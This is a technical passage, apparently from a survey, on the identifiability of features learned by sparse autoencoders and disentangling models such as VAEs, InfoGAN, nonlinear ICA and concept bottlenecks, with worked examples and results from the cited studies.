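Exactly one of the three factors is active at a time, with strength 1, and each is active equally often. The mean activation is zero and the covariance matrix is half the identity, so PCA cannot single out any direction. ICA can return at most two components, which is too few for three factors. A search by kurtosis cannot distinguish between directions either, because the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along all of them.

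An SAE whose encoder and decoder both use the three directions, with no biases, computes $\hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top e)$. The inner product of any two different directions is −½, which gives these results:

| True scores | Activation | Before ReLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.87, −0.5) | (−½, 1, −½) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
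| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.17, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

When one factor is active, the ReLU removes the interference and the code is exact. When two are active, the encoder returns each at half strength. The activation still determines the correct code, because (1, 1, 0) is the only non-negative code with at most two active entries that reproduces it. The error comes from the one-pass encoder, and different weights would not fix it. To return the first score correctly when factors 1 and 2 are active, a ReLU unit must give $d_2$ no weight. But $d_3 = -d_1 - d_2$, so the same unit would subtract the third score from the first whenever factors 1 and 3 are active.

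The last row of the table is an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which calls the loss of the second and third factors "feature vanishing". No encoder could help in this example, because the scores (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation as the true scores. The paper also shows that shrinkage can change which factor looks strongest. When two factors point in opposite directions and a third is at right angles to both, true scores of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) are recovered as (0.5, 0.2, 0).

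Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has two active factors, provided that no two true directions have a positive inner product. The true directions are then an optimal solution for the SAE, and the only one if the SAE has exactly as many components as there are factors. However, at most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can satisfy the condition on inner products, or 1,536 in a layer of 768 dimensions, and researchers routinely fit dictionaries many times larger.

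### When a sparse code is unique

The classical condition for uniqueness uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, explain, a code with at most $k$ active entries is unique if

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k.$$

If two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $D$ would map it to zero. The directions in $D$ corresponding to those entries would then be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

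The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active entry are unique, but codes with two may not be. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both produce $-d_3$. Requiring non-negative weights removes this ambiguity, so the spark condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible in general. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two directions, is easier to compute. The spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$ guarantees unique codes. This test is of little use for SAEs. With $k = 40$, it requires a coherence below 0.013, while any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.032. Yet 4,096 random directions in that space almost certainly have a spark of 769, and unique codes require only a spark of more than 80.

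Exact uniqueness is also less than one needs in practice, because SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly. If several directions are nearly dependent, very different codes can have almost the same error. The restricted isometry property excludes this by requiring

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$ and some small $\delta$. Two sparse codes with similar reconstructions must then be similar themselves.

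Two SAEs can therefore learn the same dictionary and still differ in which components they activate. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), one encoder could represent the activation (1, 1) with the first two directions and another could use the third. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder, there is another with the same accuracy that activates different components on a non-negligible share of inputs.

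They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if two conditions hold. First, both SAEs must satisfy the isometry property for the combinations of directions that occur in the data, taken two codes at a time, since checking every possible combination is impossible. Second, the data must contain sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. The remaining difference between the SAEs goes to zero with the reconstruction error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce an SAE that meets these conditions.

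### Splitting and absorption

In practice, the components depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a component for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. In feature absorption, a general component is inactive on some inputs that fit it. A component for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because a component for that word also represents its first letter.

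Absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit directions for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" produces $p + c$. Using both directions gives a penalty of 2. If the dictionary replaces $c$ with $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, a single weight of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ reproduces the activation exactly, and the weight on $p$ must be zero for that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls steadily across a continuous range of dictionaries from no absorption to full absorption, provided the specific feature (here "short") ever occurs. Absorption has a similar benefit in a TopK SAE, since it frees one of the $k$ nonzero activations.

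Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal solution of the L1 problem with non-negative weights must meet, without assuming that the data came from sparse factors. For two components whose directions are at an angle $\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of the second component's rescaled scores while the first is off. The scores are rescaled by subtracting their mean and dividing by the absolute value of the lowest centred score, so that "off" becomes −1.

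"Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so for this pair the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general component and a separate one that is active only alongside it. A dictionary can avoid this pairing by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by absorption, which turns "dog" into "dog of some other breed". Neither is evidence that the network lacks a general concept of a dog.

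Dorrell's analysis also explains why a factor that varies along one line and is active in more than half of inputs gets two components pointing in opposite directions. In a sufficiently wide dictionary, splitting can continue until every activation has its own direction, because one direction along an activation always gives a lower loss than two that add up to it. In an SAE trained on GPT-2, Dorrell found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of components on the kind of text used in training, but violations appeared on French and German text and on computer code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so passing the test does not show that the SAE is optimal.

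Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, which must be unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 components, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted components from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Components with no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 components had one for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

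To test whether an SAE's directions can be divided further, a second SAE was trained on the 49,152 directions of a first one. The second SAE had 2,304 components and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It broke a direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the description of the direction itself from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts describe much of what related directions have in common, but they explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so they are not an exact decomposition.

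### A case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that differences between SAEs are compatible with a single true dictionary. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most $K$ "atomic" features from a well-conditioned dictionary. They then prove that any smaller dictionary that also describes the activations exactly must use at least $2K$ components on some inputs. The theorem requires every possible set of $K$ features to occur together at varied strengths, which is implausible for text because many features exclude one another.

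Their second theorem, the recovery principle, has weaker requirements. If a dictionary is too small for all the features but fits the data nearly as well as its size allows, it recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the total frequency of those it has no room for. Intuitively, a single component for "tree by a sidewalk" saves space when the two appear together, but describing a lone tree then takes a correction, so separate components for trees and sidewalks do better overall. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, though far more were recovered in simulations.

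The theory predicts that common features appear in SAEs of every size, and Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 components. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 components had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while PCA dictionaries shared at most 15%. Some general components disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned in the largest ones, as the theory predicts. A component for the initial letter "a" did this, but it no longer declined when the smaller SAEs could use as many active components as the largest. Splitting may therefore result largely from setting $k$ too low.

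This seems to contradict Dorrell's result that splitting can continue without end. The results probably differ because the two analyses allow different dictionaries. Peng and colleagues compare only well-conditioned ones, which excludes a dictionary with directions for "tree", "sidewalk" and the sum of the two, since those are linearly dependent. Ordinary SAE training has no such restriction. The Einstein experiment is ambiguous for a related reason, as linear combinations alone don't establish which directions are the basic ones. Leask and colleagues broke the directions of a large SAE into those of smaller ones, while Peng and colleagues did the reverse, splitting a component for "transform" into parts for mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

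### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 components each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, and only their random initial weights differed. They then paired the components one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted a component as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder weights, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows angles of up to 46°.

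Only 42% of components were shared. Across nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's components appeared in no other run. Two SAEs with 131,072 components, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Runs agreed less when the SAEs had more components or more active entries, and more when training was longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier work on small L1 SAEs had found over 90% agreement. The unshared components were often interpretable, so a sensible description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same component. One unshared component responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description scored 0.87 for accuracy, against an average of 0.72.

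Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that high consistency is achievable, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between matched components for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This doesn't conflict with a shared fraction of 42%, because the average would also be 0.80 if 42% of matches had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine, the fraction of directions with a close match, and the stricter fraction whose encoder and decoder matches agree.

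In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 components, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a component had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Many components reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. The unstable components were active less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even at a ratio of four unstable components to one stable component.

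The unstable directions lay mostly within a similar part of the space in each run. This suggests that different runs produce different axes for the same region, as PCA can when two factors have equal variance. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, so the overlap between runs is weaker evidence than it would be if the directions shared a single plane.

### Attempts to make runs agree

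In Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the data. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On DINOv2, a vision model, the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance. Semi-NMF and convex NMF were about as stable but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

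Some of that stability may come from the restriction itself. In Fel and colleagues' measurements, about a sixth of the squared length of the archetypal directions lies along one common axis, compared with under 1% for the TopK SAE. This shared component raises the cosine between any two archetypal directions. Their published pseudocode also starts each direction at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. A common starting point can make SAEs look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, used the same random seed, and suspected that this had helped other researchers match components across its layers.

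Wang and colleagues instead impose an order on the components. During training, their SAE must reconstruct each activation from only the first few components. The cut-off varies at random, which moves the most useful components to the front. Assuming non-negative codes and a spark above $2k$, they prove that a perfect optimum recovers the true directions in order of frequency. In a synthetic test with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, the average similarity to the true dictionary was 0.81, against 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the order was more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, which order components only in groups. But overall similarity between runs was lower, and only the early components, roughly the first thousand or more, were more stable. Ordering fixes the numbering of the components, which one-to-one matching already handles, but has less effect on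 which directions an SAE learns.

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative weights (AbsTopK), added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry property, and replaced the one-pass encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. The table gives the average agreement between runs. For dictionaries, this is the cosine between matched directions. For codes, it is the number of components active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

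| Version | Synthetic data: dictionary | Synthetic data: codes | Pythia 160M: dictionary | Pythia 160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On Pythia, the ordinary TopK SAEs had fairly similar dictionaries, but their codes overlapped by only 0.40, which means two runs shared about 23 of their 40 active components. Negative weights helped most there. They also helped on the synthetic data, but those data were built with negative scores, which put TopK at a disadvantage.

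With the five-step encoder, the runs agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data and least of all on Pythia, even though it reconstructed Pythia's activations better than any other version. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on Pythia to the encoder being hard to optimise. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the synthetic ones, have no exact sparse description for the runs to converge on.

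## Training a network to separate factors: objectives and limits

One can train a network to give each factor its own coordinate, instead of searching for the factors after training. Most attempts build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* to make a broad class of probabilistic models trainable on large datasets, not to separate factors.

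A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. From an input $x$, such as an image, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of a few latent variables $y_j$. The VAE then draws each $y_j$ at random from a Gaussian with that mean and spread, and the decoder tries to reconstruct $x$ from the draws. Let $q(y|x)$ be the encoder's distribution, $p(x|y)$ the decoder's, and $p(y)$ the prior, a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Training maximises the average over inputs of

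$$\mathbb{E}_{q(y|x)}[\log p(x|y)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are the same. Here it equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

A latent that ignores the input has $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, so its KL penalty is zero. To carry information, a latent must have a mean that varies with the input and a small $\sigma_j$. If its mean has variance 0.99 and $\sigma_j$ is 0.1, the penalty averages about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) per input, so the latent is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

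### Penalising dependence between latents

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1. They reasoned that pulling the representation more strongly towards a prior with independent coordinates should make the latents independent too. The best β depends on the data and the architecture, and they used values from 5 for images of chairs to 250 for celebrity faces. Raising β makes reconstructions lose fine detail, because the latents no longer carry it.

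Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the KL term to show what β multiplies. Let $q(y)$ be the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset. The average KL term is then

$$I(x;y) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(y)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(y_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_j)\,\|\,p(y_j)\big).$$

The first part is the mutual information between the input and the latents, and the last measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior. The middle part is the total correlation. It can also be written as

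$$\mathrm{TC}(y) = \sum_j H(y_j) - H(y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, and it is zero exactly when the latents are independent. For two Gaussian latents it is 0.14 nats at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 at a correlation of 0.9. This is the same quantity that ICA minimises under the name of mutual information between components. ICA minimises it over rotations, though, while a VAE can use any function that its encoder can compute.

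β-VAE penalises all three parts. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace its poor reconstructions to the first, since a penalty on $I(x;y)$ removes information about the input. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts $\gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(y)$. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β, which is the same objective with $\gamma = \beta - 1$.

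FactorVAE and β-TCVAE differ in how they estimate total correlation, which depends on the whole dataset and takes too much computation to calculate at every step. FactorVAE takes a batch of latent vectors and shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch. This destroys any dependence between coordinates but preserves the distribution of each one. A classifier $D$ learns to tell original vectors from shuffled ones, and the average of $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ over the originals estimates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that this estimate was consistently too low but that the true value still fell during training. β-TCVAE avoids the extra network by using a somewhat biased estimate of the densities from the batch.

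Penalising total correlation alone gives a better trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction. Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE, which uses this penalty, with β-VAE on a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes. At about the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE's best average disentanglement score was 0.82 and β-VAE's was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. But low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement, because total correlation is also zero when none of the latents, or only one, depends on the input.

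A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained without a reconstruction term. A generator turns random noise into images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and nothing in this objective keeps the factors separate in the noise. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, set aside a few noise variables as a code $c$ and added a reward for mutual information between $c$ and the generated image. Because mutual information is hard to compute, they trained another network, $Q$, to infer $c$ from the image and maximised the lower bound $\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|x)] + H(c)$. On handwritten digits, a ten-way code matched the type of digit with 5% error, and two continuous codes controlled slant and width. The objective rewards codes that visibly change the image, even if one code changes several factors at once. Higgins and colleagues describe unstable training and less varied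 images as drawbacks of the method. When Kim and Mnih tried a stabilised version on the two-dimensional shapes, it separated only size, and some settings of the code produced blank images.

### Why independence does not determine the factors

A perfect VAE whose latents have no total correlation might still have found the wrong ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA, which looks for independent factors behind an unknown nonlinear mixture, has infinitely many solutions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

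The proof constructs such a map by first stretching each factor separately so that it becomes a standard Gaussian. The map then applies a rotation, which leaves independent standard Gaussians independent, and finally undoes the stretching. The table shows these steps for two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, with a rotation of 45°.

| True factors $z$ | As Gaussians | Rotated | Stretched back, $z'$ |
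|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The rival factors $z'$ are also independent and uniform. A decoder that converts $z'$ back to $z$ and then generates the image produces the same distribution of images as the original decoder does from $z$, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. The total correlation is also zero for both sets of factors. An objective that measures only the fit to the data and the independence of the latents therefore gives both models the same score.

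Linear ICA avoids this problem when the factors are not Gaussian, because the stretching makes the conversion from $z'$ back to $z$ nonlinear, and linear ICA allows only linear decoders. The only linear alternatives are rotations of the whitened data, which the Darmois–Skitovich theorem rules out when at most one factor is Gaussian. If the factors are Gaussian, no stretching is needed, so $z'$ is a rotation of $z$ and linear ICA fails too. A neural network can learn this nonlinear conversion whatever the distribution, so non-Gaussian factors do not generally make separation easier for it.

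The theorem covers arbitrary decoders. Locatello and colleagues say that learning to disentangle may still be possible in practice if the method prefers certain solutions and the data suit that preference. In the more than 12,000 models they trained, random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of objective. The objective is still used, for example in *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026), which acknowledges that unconstrained mixing functions allow infinitely many solutions.

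### Why VAEs find PCA-like directions

VAEs sometimes separate factors, which is puzzling given the theorem. Rotating the latents and having the decoder undo the rotation changes neither the reconstruction nor the Gaussian prior, which is the same in every direction. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, argue that a simplification made for convenience in the encoder breaks this symmetry. The encoder adds noise to each latent separately, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. A rotated solution would generally need correlated noise, which a standard VAE cannot represent.

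Their argument starts with the damage that the noise does. For small noise, the decoder is approximately linear around $\mu$. Let $c_j$ be the change in the output per unit change in latent $j$, so that the $c_j$ are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian. The noise then adds an expected squared error of

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2.$$

Making every $\sigma_j$ tiny would remove this error, but the KL term charges for precision. Rolínek and colleagues assume that each latent is either passive, meaning pure noise that the decoder ignores, or active with a small $\sigma_j$. The KL cost of the noise then depends only on the product of the active $\sigma_j$. With that product fixed, the best choice gives the least noise to the latents that affect the output most, with $\sigma_j$ proportional to $1/\|c_j\|$. For $d$ active latents, the remaining error is

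$$d\,\Big(\prod_j \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2\Big)^{1/d}.$$

Only the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns still depends on how the latents are rotated. This product is at least the volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span, and it equals that volume only when the columns are orthogonal. Rotating the latents doesn't change the volume, so the best rotation minimizes the product by making the columns orthogonal. If the decoder is linear, the result is PCA.

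The earlier two-factor example shows that this does not always help. The factors' directions were (2, 1) and (1, 2), each with squared length 5. With $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 1$, latents that follow the factors give an error of $2\sqrt{5 \times 5} = 10$. Latents that follow their sum and difference have columns with squared lengths 9 and 1, and an error of only 6. The lower error leads the VAE to the same wrong answer as PCA. Rotation can have an even larger effect on the error. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, turning the latents by 45° raises it from 24.5 to 52.4.

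To test the explanation, they gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites images of two-dimensional shapes, its disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09, and its decoder was nearly as far from orthogonal as a random one. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the diagonal noise with a more flexible distribution. The mutual information gap is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does. On Shapes3D, the average gap fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

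Simon and colleagues conclude that total correlation, to which the β-TCVAE paper attributed β-VAE's success, cannot be the whole explanation. They point out that normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained to assign high probability to the data, are also pushed towards independent latents but generally do not separate factors. This pressure is therefore not enough without separate noise. Their flexible VAE may differ from the standard one in other ways, such as how many latents it uses, but the results of the two experiments agree with each other and with the derivation.

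The derivation assumes small noise and a clean division into active and passive latents. The second assumption seems reasonable, because in most of Rolínek and colleagues' experiments the simplified KL loss was within 3% of the true one for over 95% of training. More seriously, the derivation predicts orthogonal columns, but these need not correspond to the true factors. If two factors change the image by equal amounts in orthogonal ways, every rotation between them is equally good, just as PCA has no unique axes among directions of equal variance.

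Requiring activations to be non-negative can break such ties. Suppose two independent factors are uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron that computes $z_1$ needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. A neuron that computes $0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$ has the same variance but needs a bias of 1.4, so its mean squared activity is 2.29 instead of 1.33. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that minimising this activity at a fixed total variance gives neurons that each follow at most one factor. A corrected version of the paper's second theorem extends the result to networks that must reconstruct linear mixtures of the factors, if the mixing directions are orthogonal and equally long and the size of the readout weights is fixed. Making the latent means of a β-VAE non-negative also improved its scores on Shapes3D.

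### Restricting the decoder

Orthogonality can also be an assumption about the data. Simon and colleagues assume independent mechanisms, the condition from earlier that different factors change the image in orthogonal ways. Gresele and colleagues first formalised this condition in 2021 as independent mechanism analysis. Simon and colleagues obtain two results that identify the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. The first requires independent factors with at most one Gaussian, as in linear ICA. The second allows dependent factors, as long as every combination of their values can occur.

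In both cases, one compares two decoders, $f$ and $g$, that produce the same images and both have orthogonal columns. The map from $g$'s factors to $f$'s has the Jacobian

$$\Delta_f^{-1} R\,\Delta_g,$$

where the $\Delta$ matrices only rescale and $R$ is orthogonal. The task is to show that $R$ merely reorders the axes or flips their signs. If every combination of values can occur, one can rescale each factor so that the possible values fill a cube. The map must send faces of the cube to faces, and this forces one column of $R$ to lie along an axis on each face. Along the edges, all of $R$ is then a fixed reordering.

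Extending the result from the edges to the interior requires an extra assumption, which rules out an $R$ that varies only when several factors change together. Simon and colleagues justify it by arguing that a real mechanism should belong to some individual factor. But this assumption is a condition on pairs of possible decoders, so it is hard to check on any real dataset. The requirement that all combinations occur is easier to interpret. Altitude and temperature meet it, since one can heat a room on a mountain, but "dog" and "Labrador" do not.

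Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. All of them fitted the data well, but those without an orthogonality penalty failed to recover the factors. Those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. However, the data satisfied the method's assumptions by construction. Enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions also remains an open problem.

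They say their result challenges the impossibility theorem, but the two are compatible, because the theorem allows any decoder. In the table of rival factors, suppose the "image" is the pair $z$. The original decoder then has orthogonal columns everywhere, while the decoder for $z'$ has them only where the two Gaussian values are equal in size, so the orthogonality assumption excludes the second decoder.

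Smoothness is another possible restriction. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) addresses identifiability for factors with Laplace-like distributions and real-analytic mixing functions, which a power series can describe around every point. The combination might help by ruling out rival decoders that convert the factors to Gaussians, rotate them and convert them back before decoding. Because the Laplace density has a sharp peak, the function that converts a Laplace factor to a Gaussian has a jump in curvature at zero. The rotation keeps the jumps from cancelling when the factors are converted back, so the rival decoder is not real-analytic. This restriction would also exclude ordinary ReLU decoders, which have kinks. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach to the problem, and *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists sparsity among the assumptions that researchers have used.

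### Auxiliary variables and pairs

Extra data can replace assumptions about the decoder. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) uses an auxiliary variable $a$, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The factors must be independent for each value of $a$, and their distributions must change enough with $a$. The paper's method, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior with a learned one, $p(y|a)$, and also gives $a$ to the encoder. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), such variables resolve the identifiability problem.

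A special case shows how this works. Suppose that $n$ factors are Gaussian with mean zero and that the variance of factor $i$ is $s_i^2(a)$. The log-density of an input contains a term for the decoder's Jacobian, which is the unknown that causes the trouble. But the decoder doesn't depend on $a$, so the term cancels when one subtracts the log-densities for two values of $a$:

$$\log p(x|a) - \log p(x|a_0) = -\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(\frac{1}{s_i^2(a)} - \frac{1}{s_i^2(a_0)}\Big)z_i^2 + \text{constant}.$$

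Any rival factors $z'$ of the same kind must give the same differences. With $n+1$ sufficiently different values of $a$, one can solve for the squares:

$$z_i^2 = \sum_j A_{ij}\,z_j'^2 + b_i.$$

Differentiating gives $z_i\,\partial z_i/\partial z'_j = A_{ij}z'_j$, so every $A_{ij}z'_j$ is zero wherever $z_i = 0$. The points with $z_i = 0$ form a surface of dimension $n-1$. If two of the $A_{ij}$ were non-zero, two of the $z'_j$ would be zero across that whole surface, which would leave it only $n-2$ dimensions. Each factor therefore depends on a single rival factor. The argument works even for Gaussian factors, because rotating them no longer keeps them independent once a change in $a$ makes their variances unequal.

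Pairs of inputs that differ in only a few factors can serve the same purpose. In the earlier table, going from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.9) changes one true factor but both rival factors, which go from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.97). A method that uses the fact that only one factor differs can therefore reject the rival factors. The InfoGAN paper describes early methods that held part of the representation fixed for pairs known to match in all but one factor, and another method that used consecutive video frames. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that knowing how many factors changed is enough, even without knowing which ones. In practice, their algorithm uses the encoder's output to estimate which latents stayed the same, then averages those latents across the pair.

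A weaker kind of pair is two views of the same factors. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) studies canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for functions of the two views that correlate as strongly as possible. For certain distributions, including the Gaussian, CCA recovers the factors up to an affine map, meaning a linear mixture plus a constant. This leaves a linear problem, which ICA could then solve unless the factors are Gaussian.

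### Concept labels

With labelled data, the user chooses the factors. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues train a network to predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then to predict the species from those concepts alone. The loss adds the error on each concept to the error on the final task. At test time, a person can correct a wrongly predicted concept, and the model updates its final prediction accordingly. In identifying birds and grading knee X-rays, these models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

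Training each coordinate to match a concept label avoids the impossibility theorem because the labels fix what each coordinate represents. However, this usually requires concept labels for every training example and covers only the labeled concepts. A coordinate can also encode information beyond its label. If the network passes on a probability instead of a yes or no, small differences, such as 0.91 versus 0.97, can encode other properties that help with the task.

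Concept whitening is closer to ICA. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a normalisation layer inside the network with one that whitens the activations and then rotates them. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian, while concept whitening uses example images of each concept, which may come from a separate dataset. In its simplest form, with $m_j$ as the average whitened activation for examples of concept $j$, it looks for the orthogonal matrix $Q$, with columns $q_j$, that solves

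$$\max_Q \sum_j q_j^\top m_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I.$$

Each concept's examples then score as highly as possible, on average, along that concept's own axis. Training alternates between updating the network's weights on the main task with $Q$ fixed and updating $Q$ on the concept examples with the weights fixed.

In the two-factor example, the whitened coordinates were $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Their average is $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ over inputs with $z_1 = 1$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ over inputs with $z_2 = 1$. Using these averages as $q_1$ and $q_2$ recovers both factors with the right order and signs, and would even if the factors were Gaussian.

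Correlated concepts are still a problem because whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a correlation of 0.5, their average activations after whitening are 60° apart, but the axes must be 90° apart. The best compromise puts each axis 15° from its concept's average activation, so each axis has a correlation of 0.97 with its own concept and 0.26 with the other.

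## Why a linear method can be enough after ordinary training

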